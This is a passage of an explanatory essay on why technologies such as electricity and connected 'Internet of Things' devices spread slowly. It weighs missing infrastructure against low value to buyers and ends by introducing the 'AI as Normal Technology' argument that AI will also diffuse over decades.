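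Records of individual factories can help separate these causes, which national figures cannot do. For *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) collected state reports on North Carolina manufacturers, including 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over that period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with those that did not, so mills that were slow to electrify gave up those gains.

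Existing water power, limited credit and distance from the grid held mills back from electrifying. Mills with water power electrified less readily than mills with steam, which fits David's point about sound old equipment, since a dam and water wheel were costly to build but cheap to run. Mills owned by corporations electrified more readily than those owned by partners or individuals, who probably found it harder to borrow. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid hardly reached further.

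### General-purpose technologies and the productivity J-curve

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg turned cases like this into a theory in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). A general-purpose technology is used in many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity and the microchip are the standard examples.

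The inventions in the adopting industries make the theory relevant to delay. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to design machine tools around motors, and more such tools enlarge the market for motors, which pays for better ones. Each side benefits from the other's spending but cannot charge for the benefit it provides, so both invest less, and later, than would be best for them jointly. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models the result as a cycle with two phases. Output grows slowly or falls while firms develop the complementary inventions, and faster growth begins only when there are enough of them.

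Official statistics make the early phase look worse than it is, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Statisticians measure productivity growth as what is left over after they account for inputs:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 while the number of workers stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten workers have produced something valuable, but the accounts don't include it. Later the redesign lets all 100 workers make 120 units a year. Measured productivity is now 20 percent above its starting level, which overstates the gain because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier redesign.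 The measurement error falls below zero and then rises above it, so its graph over time is shaped like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment by comparing firms' stock market values with their recorded assets. If a dollar of computer equipment adds more than a dollar to a firm's market value, they attribute much of the excess to unrecorded training, software and reorganisation. Their 2021 version, which adjusts US figures for investment related to computers, puts the level of productivity 15.9 percent above the official one at the end of 2017. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the estimate is better evidence that official figures understated productivity than of how much they did.

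*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence, from Census Bureau surveys that asked American manufacturing plants about AI in 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI had lower productivity at first, by 1.3 percent for a one-standard-deviation difference in use. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, estimated a loss of about 44 percent, but only for plants on the margin of adopting. Some of the loss was real and some reflected gaps in the accounts. Plants built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from dropping management routines that had worked well. Early adopters that survived grew faster afterwards.

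The J-curve describes what happens after a firm adopts a technology, so it does not by itself explain why adoption starts late. It does explain why a sensible manager might wait, because the costs are certain and come first, and a competitor who adopts earlier may work out the new layout, which others can then copy.

### What a connected device needed

A thermostat that its owner can adjust from the office depends on more things than a factory motor did. The dates when those things became common in the United States are approximate.

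| Complement | What the device needed it for | First available | In wide use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home broadband | A connection that is always on and does not tie up the telephone line | Late 1990s | Half of adults by about 2007 |
| Wi-Fi | Reaching that connection without a cable to every room | Standard 1997, popular products 1999 | Half of homes by about 2011 |
| Smartphone | A screen and controls the device maker does not have to supply | iPhone 2007, app store 2008 | Half of adults by 2013 |
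| Cloud services | A rented server to store readings and pass on commands | Amazon's, 2006 | Amazon's service for connected devices, 2015 |
| Cheap Wi-Fi chip | Adding a connection without raising the price much | 2014, at a few dollars | Within a year or two |
| Low-power long-range network | Years of battery life in places without Wi-Fi | Around 2010 | Cellular standards finished 2016 |

The last pieces of infrastructure for home devices to come into wide use were smartphones, in 2013, and cloud services and cheap chips, around 2015. Rapid growth in connected devices began soon after, around 2016. This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because "wide use" has no natural threshold, and someone who already knew when growth began could choose a threshold that fits. The match is much looser if we count from when the technologies were first available, which was 2006 for cloud services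 and 2007 for smartphones.

The smartphone may have mattered most. Before it, every maker had to supply its own controls. X10's control unit cost almost three times as much as a module, and General Electric's Homeminder had to use the household's television. Once a maker has a phone app, providing it to another customer costs nothing.

Outside the home, more of the infrastructure was missing, and it arrived later. TechRadar's *The challenges facing mass adoption of IoT*, from late 2016, describes an industry still waiting for suitable networks. Most devices far from a Wi-Fi router used second-generation mobile phone networks because nothing else was available. These were too expensive, and drained batteries too fast, for a sensor that sends a few readings a day. Start-ups such as Sigfox had built cheaper networks, and the mobile industry finished three competing standards that year. William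 Webb, who ran a group promoting another standard, thought that makers held back because "they do not know which chip to install". By his account, Sigfox had 7 million connections after five years. Reaching 50 billion devices in ten years would have taken about 13 million new ones a day.

Some of what was missing resembled David's factory redesign. Olivier Pauzet of Sierra Wireless, which makes communication modules, told TechRadar that the main obstacle was neither technology nor cost. A firm that used to sell air compressors, for example, now had to sell compressed air as a service and prove from the data that it had delivered. Pilgrim Beart, whose company had supplied home devices to British Gas, found that the app was simple and that 80 percent of the time and money went on managing devices in the field, which meant dealing with flat batteries, lost connections and security updates. Nobody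 could buy the knowledge of how to do this in 1990, or for a long time afterwards.

### Internet addresses

People often also cite a shortage of internet addresses. In his 2011 forecast, Dave Evans of Cisco listed the move to IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, among the main barriers. The older version, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion (2^32) addresses, too few for 50 billion devices.

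The dates don't fit this explanation. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out only in February 2011, so a shortage cannot explain why connected devices spread slowly in the three decades before that. Their growth then sped up just as addresses became scarce, while IPv6 was still rare. Only about 1 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6 in late 2012, and about 10 percent at the start of 2016.

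Address scarcity did little harm because devices share addresses. A home router has one public address and gives each device a private one that thousands of other homes also use. When a thermostat sends a message, the router replaces the private address with its own, records which device sent it, and passes the reply back. Engineers described this technique, network address translation, in 1994. Many connected devices, such as Zigbee bulbs and Bluetooth tags, have no internet address and reach the internet through a hub or a phone.

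Sharing an address makes a device harder to reach from outside the home. A router normally blocks messages that nobody inside the home has asked for, so a phone elsewhere cannot contact the thermostat directly. Instead, the thermostat keeps a connection open to its maker's server, and the phone sends commands there. The thermostat therefore doesn't need its own public address, but somebody has to pay for the server for as long as the device is in use. When the smart home company Insteon abruptly shut down its servers in 2022, its customers could no longer control their lights from the app.

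IPv6 has been more useful to mobile operators, which have millions of devices on a single network. It was convenient for connected devices but not necessary for their spread.

### Why several missing complements make a long delay

A technology that needs five complements isn't useful until the last one arrives. If each complement has the same small chance of arriving in any given year, independently of the others, and takes 10 years on average, the technology will take more than 20 years on average to become useful.

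With five still missing, the first arrives after an average of 10/5 = 2 years, because any of the five will do. Four remain, and the next of them takes 10/4 = 2.5 years. The later gaps average 3.3, 5 and 10 years:

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 22.8 years

The wait for the final complement takes 10 of those 23 years. During that time the technology has four of its five requirements in place but almost no users, so an observer may reasonably conclude that nobody wants it.

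By the same arithmetic, removing a single bottleneck often shortens the wait only a little. Halving the expected time for one complement, from 10 years to five, cuts the expected wait only from 22.8 years to about 21.2. Even if that complement had been there from the start, it would still be 20.8 years.

The wait for all five complements depends on how much their arrival times vary. If each were equally likely to arrive at any point in the first 20 years, the average arrival time would still be 10 years, but the wait for all five would average about 16.7. If each took exactly 10 years, the wait would be 10. The wait is also shorter when complements tend to arrive together, and those for connected devices were only partly independent. Wi-Fi was worth having mainly in homes with broadband, and smartphones and cheap Wi-Fi chips both gained from falling chip prices.

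### Network effects and critical mass

For some devices, the complements include other users. A telephone is useless to its only owner and becomes more valuable with each person who gets one, which economists call a network effect. Jeffrey Rohlfs of Bell Laboratories analysed its consequences in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974). Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), added that buyers choose according to how large they expect a network to become.

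The textbook version appears in Easley and Kleinberg (2012), in *Network Effects*. Give every potential user a number x, spread evenly from 0 to 1, that measures how much the person cares about the service. If a fraction n of people use it, it is worth x times n to person x. Those who care most join first, so when a fraction n has joined, the least keen member has x = 1 − n. That person is just willing to pay when

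n(1 − n) = price

At a price of 0.16, the equation has two solutions, n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. If people expect 21 percent to join, the service is worth the price to everyone whose x is at least 0.16/0.21 = 0.76, which is 24 percent of people. Once they see 24 percent, 33 percent want to join, then 51, 69 and 77, and the network settles at 80 percent. If they expect 19 percent instead, only 16 percent join, and at 16 percent nobody finds the service worth the price. The critical mass is therefore 20 percent.

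A network with no users is also stable, because if everyone expects nobody to join, nobody does. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto call this kind of outcome a self-fulfilling expectations equilibrium. The same good product can therefore end up with 80 percent of people or with none. Lowering the price to 0.09 reduces the critical mass to 10 percent, while at prices above 0.25 no network of any size can last.

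The trap also depends on the assumption that the product is worthless on its own. Suppose the device alone is worth 0.2x to each person, in addition to the x times n they get from the network. At a price of 0.16, 20 percent of people now buy it even if nobody else does. Their purchases make it worth buying for 60 percent, and the share climbs to about 85 percent with no outside help. A device that is useful enough on its own therefore has no critical mass to reach. Network effects can hold back a telephone for decades, but they can hold back a connected light switch only if it offers little more than an ordinary one.

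### Rival home standards and Matter

Owners of connected lamps benefit from other owners mainly indirectly, because a standard with many users attracts more manufacturers and so more products that work together. Rival standards split those users. If 45 percent of households are ready to buy and all choose the same standard, it passes the 20 percent mark and grows to 80 percent. If they divide evenly between three incompatible standards, each has 15 percent and all three fail.

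Connected home devices used several competing standards and control systems. Z-Wave and Zigbee followed X10 in the early 2000s, and Apple introduced HomeKit in 2014. Amazon, Google and Samsung each built their own system for controlling other companies' products. A buyer had to check that a lock worked with a particular hub, and a manufacturer had to choose which systems to support or pay to support them all.

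Yet no single standard won, and the market did not collapse either. Hagiu and Yoffie (2013) write in *Network Effects* that one network takes a whole market only if network effects outweigh customers' demand for variety and it is expensive to switch networks or use several at once. In the home, using several was inconvenient but cheap, because the apps were free and some hubs and speakers contained more than one kind of radio. Households could tolerate the inconvenience, which weakened the pressure on companies to agree on one standard.

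In December 2019 Amazon, Apple and Google joined the Zigbee Alliance, the industry body behind the Zigbee standard, to develop a common standard. The group released it as Matter in October 2022. A Matter device communicates over the home's Wi-Fi or over Thread, a low-power radio network, and its owner can control it from several companies' apps at once. Matter uses IPv6, but only inside the home, so it works even if the household's internet provider does not support IPv6.

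Many manufacturers have adopted Matter, but the range of devices it covers has grown gradually. The first version included bulbs, plugs, locks and thermostats. Robot vacuum cleaners and large kitchen appliances were added a year later, and cameras only in November 2025. That same month IKEA, one of the largest sellers of cheap smart bulbs, announced 21 new Matter products. As of 2026, all the big home platforms support Matter. The number of certified products shows what companies offer, but it is little guide to how many homes use Matter rather than a manufacturer's own app.

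Matter was also released too late to explain the take-off, since it came out in 2022 and connected devices already outnumbered phones and computers by 2020. It hasn't brought a visible surge since then either, as the total for 2025 fell well short of IoT Analytics' 2020 forecast. Rival standards made connected homes more annoying to use and probably reduced the number of devices in them, but they did not stop the devices from spreading.

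### Whether the missing infrastructure was a cause or an effect

Companies build networks and agree on standards when they expect customers, so the infrastructure may have been missing because few people wanted the devices. In that case, its absence doesn't explain why the devices spread slowly. Jamie Moss, an analyst at the research firm Ovum, described a circular problem to TechRadar. Modems had to cost about $2 for connected devices to sell in huge numbers, but they could cost that little only if makers were already producing them in huge numbers.

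The history of electricity partly supports the objection, since it shows that a supplier with enough to gain can create demand for its own product. Edison's company encouraged the use of motors because its generators ran mainly in the evening, for lighting, and daytime customers cost little extra to serve. Damron notes that the Southern Power Company invested in cotton mills from 1905 in order to sell them electricity. Demand was also weak at first, because steam already met most factories' needs. Wengenroth points out in *How They Won the Market* that electricity could hardly compete with steam on the cost of energy, so suppliers had to look for things that motors could do and steam could not.

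Other evidence points the opposite way. Rivers largely determined where hydroelectric plants could go, and the mills in Damron's study electrified sooner if they happened to be near a plant. For those mills, the supply of power affected adoption regardless of how keen their owners were.

Demand for thermostats and smart locks had almost no influence on when broadband, Wi-Fi, smartphones and rented servers spread, so their absence before about 2010 was a genuine obstacle to connected devices. Broadband spread because people wanted the web and then video, and Wi-Fi spread with laptops. Smartphones spread because of the many other things a phone does, and rented servers spread with online business in general. By contrast, companies built the low-power networks, the $2 modem, the software for managing devices and Matter for connected devices, and would have built them sooner if the market had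 looked larger.

China offers a rough test of what happens when the network is built first. In 2017 its government told the state-owned operators to build a national network on NB-IoT, one of the low-power standards finished the year before, and to reach 600 million connections by 2020. Coverage grew quickly, but at the start of 2020 there were only about 100 million connections. The network clearly helped, and China now has more than a third of the world's connected devices, but customers took up the network more slowly than the operators built it.

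Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory implies that which came first often has no answer, because each side's investment depends on the other's. That is a fair description of the industrial networks, but not of X10, which ran on the wiring that every house already had and needed no broadband, Wi-Fi, phone or server. Even if its maker's count of 100 million units is right, at a dozen to a house they would have reached only about eight million houses, when the United States alone had about 100 million households. Video recorders, which also needed only a socket and a television, were in about two thirds of American homes by 1990.

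## The view that the devices were not worth buying

X10 reached few homes even though it needed none of the missing infrastructure, so lack of interest is the likelier explanation. Some people in the industry think lack of interest also explains why connected devices in general spread slowly. They argue that the devices cost a lot and did little for most of those thirty years, so people were right not to buy them, and that it was a mistake to call the devices "ready" in 1982, or even in 2010.

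The tractor is a good precedent. American farmers could buy one from 1910, but few did before 1920, and the switch from horses took until about 1960. Stokey explains in *Technology Diffusion* (2020) that this long puzzled economists, until Manuelli and Seshadri added up the whole cost of each kind of power, including the driver's wages. The price of tractors, adjusted for quality, fell fastest before 1920, when hardly anyone was buying. Farm wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s, then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War. A tractor mainly saves labour, so a farmer who kept his horses in 1925 probably chose the cheaper option.

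### Each buyer's threshold

Economists express this idea in the threshold model. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) bases the model on three assumptions. People place different values on a product, and those values follow a bell curve. The cost stays the same or falls. Each person buys once the product's value to them exceeds its cost. If the cost keeps falling, ownership follows an S-curve, even though everyone knows about the product from the start and nobody copies other buyers.

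Suppose a connection adds $200 to the price of an appliance and that this cost falls by 20 percent a year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is given by

0.8^t = 0.1, so t = ln 10 / ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3 years

Suppose also that the connection is worth $40 to the average household, with a standard deviation of $15.

| Year | Cost of the connection | Households for which it is worth buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
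| 0 | $200 | none |
| 5 | $66 | 4% |
| 6 | $52 | 20% |
| 7 | $42 | 45% |
| 8 | $34 | 67% |
| 10 | $21 | 89% |

Almost no households buy in the first five years, and then most buy within the next five. If the connection is worth a tenth as much to everyone, $4 on average, the same curve arrives 10.3 years later, so the start lag is longer but the spread time doesn't change. Low value would therefore produce a long quiet period followed by rapid growth, and so would a missing complement.

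The delay becomes permanent if the part of the cost that never falls is more than the connection is worth. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, half an hour spent setting up a device costs $10, however cheap the chips become, so hardly anyone buys a connection worth $4.

Buyers may also reasonably wait even after a device is worth more than it costs. Hall and Khan point out that buyers are choosing between buying now and buying later, because they pay most of the cost upfront and cannot get it back. A $100 thermostat that saves $15 a year for ten years more than pays for itself. But if the price falls 20% a year, waiting a year loses $15 of savings and takes $20 off the price. Waiting saves money until the price drops below $75, which takes two years. Doubt about whether the savings are real is a reason to wait longer.

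In 1961 Edwin Mansfield tested how profit and cost affected the adoption of twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and the railways. Half the large firms in an industry adopted an innovation within 7.8 years on average, though the time ranged from 0.9 to 15 years. Firms were faster to adopt innovations that were more profitable and slower to adopt those that took a larger share of their assets. His equation fits almost perfectly, but it uses six fitted numbers to explain twelve cases, so the close fit means little. According to Stokey, both effects keep the same direction when tin cans, the most unusual case, are left out.

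### When the parts became cheap

The parts of a connected device became cheap at very different times. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2014 that the average price of a sensor had fallen from $1.30 to 60 cents in ten years, or about 7 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 30 years. The slow decline probably mattered little, because a $1.30 sensor was never a serious obstacle to selling a $249 thermostat.

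The price of radios fell more suddenly. Around 2012, a Wi-Fi module for a small device cost roughly $10 or more even in bulk, and from 2014 it cost a few dollars. By a common rule of thumb, each dollar of parts adds about three dollars to the retail price, so the radio in a light bulb or plug went from adding about $30 to less than $10. This happened shortly before 2016, when connected devices passed a tenth of their expected total.

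Power has improved least. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile radios all need at least 100 milliwatts to run continuously, according to the engineer Pete Warden's *Why has the Internet of Things failed?* (2024). Two AA batteries hold about 6 watt-hours, so they would last 60 hours at that rate. A Wi-Fi device that wakes for one second in every hundred could run on them for about eight months, but a command would take 50 seconds on average to reach it. Zigbee and the low-energy version of Bluetooth, which phones began to support in 2011, wake far more briefly, and this made battery-powered sensors practical in homes with a hub or phone nearby.

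None of this applies to lamps, refrigerators and televisions, which are plugged in. For those products the radio was the last part to become cheap, by about 2015. If cost had been the only obstacle, connected versions of all of them should have spread soon afterwards.

### Webb and Hatton on what to connect

William Webb, the wireless engineer who complained in 2016 that makers did not know which chip to install, later decided that many of them should not have installed one. In 2020 he and the analyst Matt Hatton published a book on why the industry had fallen so far short of 50 billion devices. Their slides from the same year, *The IoT Myth* (Webb and Hatton, 2020), go through a list of products. A connected kettle is little use to anyone who isn't standing beside it. A Bluetooth iron cost over $1,000. Amazon's Dash button, which reordered one household product at a press, competed with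 its likely buyers' phones, and Amazon dropped it in March 2019. Webb and Hatton conclude that connecting most things brings "minimal" value and significant complexity, security risk and cost, so the threshold for connecting a device should be fairly high.

Hatton writes in *The Internet of Things Myth part 1* (2020) that the price of connectivity plummeted in the early 2010s and better software made devices much easier to deploy, yet few uses reached a tipping point in the second half of the decade. He also blames makers for treating durable goods like phone apps. People replace a phone every two or three years but expect a garage door or a lighting system to last far longer, and some makers had shut off such products while customers were still using them. A careful buyer will therefore expect fewer years of use from a connected device and value it less.

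The best business example for this view is the connected rubbish bin. A bin that reports when it is full could save the cost of emptying half-full ones, but the organisation that empties the bins has fixed routes, a set number of lorries and staff on contracts. It cannot send someone out whenever a bin fills up, so the information is almost worthless to it, even though it is correct. This is close to Paul David's account of electric motors, which saved little until owners rebuilt their factories. The case could support either explanation, because one person may call the bin useless and another may say that the collection service has not yet reorganised.

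Besides low value, Webb and Hatton describe obstacles that amount to missing complements. An airport that wants to track all its equipment, for example, must choose a radio technology, find modules of the right shape, trust that the network will last ten years, and write software of a kind airports have no experience writing. Webb and Hatton still think 50 billion devices is plausible and that the forecasters were wrong only about the date.

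### How many appliances go online

Warden's evidence is about people who already own the devices. He writes that fewer than half of internet-capable appliances ever get connected, and that manufacturers have told him of rates below 30 percent. He first blames setup. A refrigerator has no keyboard, so its owner must install an app, create an account and repeat this for every brand. He also thinks the features are mostly useless. An engineer who had spent six months on a connected dishwasher told him that nobody on the team could find a good reason to connect it, since someone has to be there to load it. Warden's own company sells speech interfaces that work without a network, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

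He attributes the figure to an unnamed survey from the year before. It most likely comes from a Wall Street Journal report of January 2023, which was not based on a survey. Pixel Envy's *Smart Appliances From LG and Whirlpool Often Remain Disconnected From the Internet* quotes the passage. LG said that fewer than half of the smart appliances it had sold stay connected, and Whirlpool said that more than half of its own do. These differing statements count only appliances that stay connected, and some of the others may have been online for a while. Knight suggests in *Smart appliance buyers aren't keeping their devices connected to the Internet* that a changed password or router could account for some of them.

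A survey supports Warden anyway. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2022) asked a representative sample of 2,084 American adults in October 2022 about eight kinds of large appliance. Twenty-one percent owned a smart one, 9 percent had one connected, and 7 percent used the connected features. For example, 4 percent had a connected washing machine, and 9 percent had a smart one that was offline. Across all eight kinds, there were about 17 connected appliances and 39 unconnected smart ones per hundred people, so about 30 percent of the smart appliances were online. This figure is rough because the survey rounds its percentages, but it matches what manufacturers told Warden. A year earlier, 17 percent of adults owned a smart appliance and 5 percent had one connected, so the share of owners who connect them may be rising.

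Ownership of smart appliances has grown slowly. *Less Than 5% of U.S. Broadband Households Own a Smart Appliance* (Parks Associates, 2016) reported that 18 percent of households had intended to buy one in late 2015. *23% of US Internet Households Now Own at Least One Smart Appliance*, from the same market research firm, reported that ownership rose from 15 percent in 2020 to 23 percent in 2025, with only 3 percent of households buying one each year. Some owners did not choose the connection. LG now builds it into 80 to 90 percent of the appliances it sells, according to Knight, so a family that needs a new washing machine often gets a smart one by default.

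Owners who leave a smart appliance offline are the best evidence for the low-value view. They have already paid for the connection, and most have Wi-Fi and a smartphone, so neither price nor infrastructure is stopping them. Difficult setup might be, since Parks Associates' *52% of DIY Smart Home Users Report Setup or Connectivity Issues* (2025) found that about half of the people who install their own devices run into problems. But people put up with the same problems for a new phone. In a Wall Street Journal passage reposted on Slashdot, Henry Kim, who runs LG's smart home platform in the United States, said that "a consumer doesn't see the true value that manufacturers see".

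### Radio tags in shops

Kevin Ashton coined the phrase "Internet of Things" for radio tags, which a powerful customer tried to force into use before they were worth buying. The Auto-ID Center's founders had wanted a ten-cent tag, and by 2001 the goal was five cents. They hoped that at that price manufacturers would tag everything they sold.

In June 2003 Walmart, the largest retailer in the world, told its top 100 suppliers to put radio tags on their cases and pallets by January 2005. The tags then cost several times the five-cent target. A University of Arkansas study in 2005 found that Walmart shops using the tags had 16 percent fewer empty shelves than similar shops without them. But suppliers paid for the tags, and most gained little from them. Many stuck them on just before the goods left the warehouse and made no other use of them, a practice the trade called "slap and ship". The tags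 also worked less well on cases of tinned food and drinks, because metal and liquids interfere with radio signals.

Walmart never got the universal tagging it had announced. By 2007 it had moved its efforts away from its distribution centres. In 2008 its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, threatened to charge suppliers $2 or more for each untagged pallet, and a year later it cut the charge to 12 cents.

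The tags were better suited to clothing. A shop may stock one style of jeans in 40 combinations of size and colour, and staff counting by hand often lose track of which are on the shelf. With tags, whose signal passes through fabric, one person can count a whole department in minutes using a hand-held reader. Many clothing chains sell their own brands, so the company that pays for the tags also gains from them. A ten-cent tag adds 0.3 percent to the cost of a $30 shirt but 10 percent to that of a $1 tin of soup, and ten cents is several times a grocer's profit on the tin.

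Marks & Spencer in Britain was an early user, and Walmart began tagging jeans and underwear in 2010. Inditex, which owns Zara, followed across its shops from 2014. In 2022 Walmart extended its tagging requirement to home goods, toys and electronics. By 2023 chipmakers were shipping more than 40 billion tags a year, compared with the 2.5 billion that Sanjay Sarma expected for 2012. As the threshold model implies, the technology spread first where it was worth most to the company paying for it, and a mandate from the most powerful buyer in retail did not change that order.

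### Televisions and refrigerators

Comparing products that use the same infrastructure is a way to test whether missing infrastructure or low value was the main cause of the delay. If it was missing infrastructure, the products should have taken off at about the same time. If it was low value, they should have taken off at different times, and a few very useful ones should have found buyers before the infrastructure was in place, because some buyers would gain enough to pay for a substitute for it.

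Televisions and refrigerators are both plugged in and can use the same home broadband and Wi-Fi. LG sold an internet refrigerator as early as 2000, for about $20,000, and Samsung announced its first in 2013, according to Consumer Reports' *When Will Your Smart Appliance Turn Dumb?*. In 2022, only 3 percent of American adults had a connected refrigerator. Televisions with built-in internet apps became common around 2010, and in 2025, 89 percent of American adults had a smart television as their main set, according to Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey*.

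Ownership figures exaggerate the gap, because almost all televisions now sold are smart and people replace televisions more often than refrigerators. Figures on use partly avoid this problem. In the European Union in 2024, 58 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had used an internet-connected television in the previous three months, and 13 percent had used a smart home appliance, according to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025).

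The low-value view fits this difference well. In focus groups for *Connected Consumer Products Market Research Report* (Richelson, Costello and Kurlak, 2025), people from the north-western United States considered a connected television essential for streaming. The best-known feature of a connected refrigerator was that it could display their photographs, and many saw no reason to pay for that. Most people had heard of such products, since 91 percent of the 2,001 people in the accompanying survey knew that home appliances could connect to the internet.

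But streaming services are themselves a complement. Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom* (2018) quotes a director of the British communications regulator, who credited them with creating "tremendous demand for connected TVs". Before Netflix began streaming in 2007, a connected television would have had little online content to show. A supporter of the infrastructure view can therefore say that refrigerators still lack the last complement they need, as televisions did before streaming. Nobody can refute this, because someone can always imagine a future service that would make a connected refrigerator worthwhile. The argument also doesn't help with forecasting unless someone can name the missing complement in advance.

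### Lorries and homes

Vehicle tracking is harder for the infrastructure view to explain, because it spread before most of the infrastructure existed. In 1988 the American company Qualcomm began selling a system that let haulage firms locate their lorries and exchange messages with drivers by satellite. It cost several thousand dollars a vehicle, and by the late 1990s well over 100,000 lorries had it. Cheap mobile data networks, smartphones and rented servers did not yet exist. Haulage firms paid for satellite links instead, because an idle lorry and driver are expensive.

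Haulage firms were also more likely to buy devices that were worth more to them. In 1998 Thomas Hubbard compared two devices, in work that Hall and Khan summarise. A trip recorder stored a lorry's speed and stops, which the firm could read only when the lorry came back. A more advanced system also reported the lorry's location and let the dispatcher talk to the driver live. Both were worth more to firms whose lorries worked far from base or carried urgent loads. Firms with long-term customers mainly wanted to check on their drivers, and a trip recorder was enough for that. Firms that found loads one at a time were more likely to buy the advanced system, which helped them send the nearest lorry. All these firms could buy the same satellite service, so its availability does not explain why they bought different devices.

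For most buyers, then, the lack of a network made connected devices very expensive rather than impossible to use. A household in 1990 could in principle have controlled its heating by satellite, but it would have spent thousands of dollars to save perhaps a hundred a year. A haulier could justify the same spending. On this reading, broadband and smartphones simply lowered the cost further, and the threshold model covers both explanations.

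### Smart meters and emergency calls

Smart meters, which send readings to the electricity company, had a similar early success. Between 2001 and 2006, years before smartphones, Italy's largest electricity company, Enel, fitted about 30 million of them. The meters sent their data along the power lines to a nearby substation, a method related to X10's, and from there over the mobile phone network. Enel saved money on meter readers and stolen electricity. Because it was both the buyer and the main beneficiary, it did not need its customers to see any value in the devices.

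Elsewhere in Europe, governments had to push for smart meters. A 2009 European Union law asked member states to give them to 80 percent of electricity customers by 2020, wherever a study showed that the benefits would exceed the costs. Germany's 2013 study found that the benefits would not exceed the costs for small households, so the government limited its programme, in effect applying the threshold model as national policy. By 2020 the EU was 200 million meters short of the initial mandates, according to Hatton.

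Infrastructure caused delays too. British suppliers began fitting smart meters before the national network for them was ready, and many early meters stopped sending readings when a customer changed supplier. Even so, the programme put meters into many homes that would not have bought one. In YouGov's *In Britain's smart homes, a few devices dominate the market*, 39 percent of Britons report having a smart meter, 14 percent a smart thermostat and 3 percent a smart refrigerator.

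Emergency-call units in cars are a purer case of a mandate, because drivers see no benefit until a crash. The EU's system, eCall, dials the emergency number after a serious accident and sends the car's position. The European Commission first hoped that carmakers would fit it voluntarily from about 2009. Carmakers and member states were slow to act, and the law that followed applied only to new models approved from 31 March 2018. Hatton puts the resulting shortfall at up to 100 million units. The delay accounts for nearly all of that, since Europeans register roughly 12 million new cars a year.

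Both devices were required by law, so no buyer had to be persuaded of their value, yet both arrived years late. Even with a mandate, governments must agree on a standard, build the network or the call centres, and wait for people to replace their old cars. Low value therefore cannot fully explain slow adoption. But emergency-call units would probably have spread far more slowly without a law, since carmakers had years to fit them by choice.

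### Where the record cannot decide

Surveys conflict on whether cost or lack of need does more to keep people from buying the devices. Among Europeans who had never used any connected device, 41 percent told Eurostat that they had no need of one and only 9 percent mentioned cost. When Consumer Reports asked Americans in 2022 about the drawbacks of smart appliances, the most common answer was cost, at 52 percent, while 42 percent cited lack of need. Part of the difference arises because the surveys asked about different products, and a large appliance costs far more than a smart plug. The two answers also overlap, since someone who would pay $20 for a feature that costs $200 could truthfully give either one.

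There is even less evidence for the period before about 2010. Almost nobody sold useful connected devices to households then, so apart from X10 and a few similar products, there are no records of people turning them down. Most South Korean homes had broadband by about 2002, several years before most American homes did, and connected appliances did not become common there at that time. But the connected refrigerators cost as much as a car, and their owners had no smartphones, so both explanations predict that result.

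The evidence is clearer for the years after 2015. Homes had the infrastructure by then and radios were cheap, but washing machines and refrigerators stayed mostly offline while connected televisions and speakers spread. Low value explains this difference better than any missing prerequisite does. We can't tell from this how much earlier connected televisions or speakers would have spread if broadband and cheap chips had come in 1990, because no country had them then.

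## The case that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies

Most connected devices needed networks, phones and cheap chips that arrived late, and many were still not worth connecting once those existed. AI may face similar delays. The best-known argument that it will is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

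"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI's effects will depend on what people and institutions do with it, as electricity's did. The word does not mean minor, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The paper argues against the view that AI will soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything, and that the usual obstacles will then stop mattering.

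### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from the theory of diffusion that Everett Rogers made standard. They divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and speed limits for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What limits its speed |
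| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of whether it helps professionals | Unreliable results, and the last details of a real job |
| Use by individuals | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, habits and safety |
| Change in organisations and law | Highly personalised services | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

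The limit on models matters least to the argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would hold even if models improved arbitrarily fast.

"AI as Normal Technology" compares chess with driving to show why AI products can take a long time to develop. AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better driving allows more driving, which produces better data. But this process took over two decades, because a car that is still learning can kill someone, and companies could only widen its use step by step. Firms also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers have to learn it one industry, and sometimes one firm, at a time.

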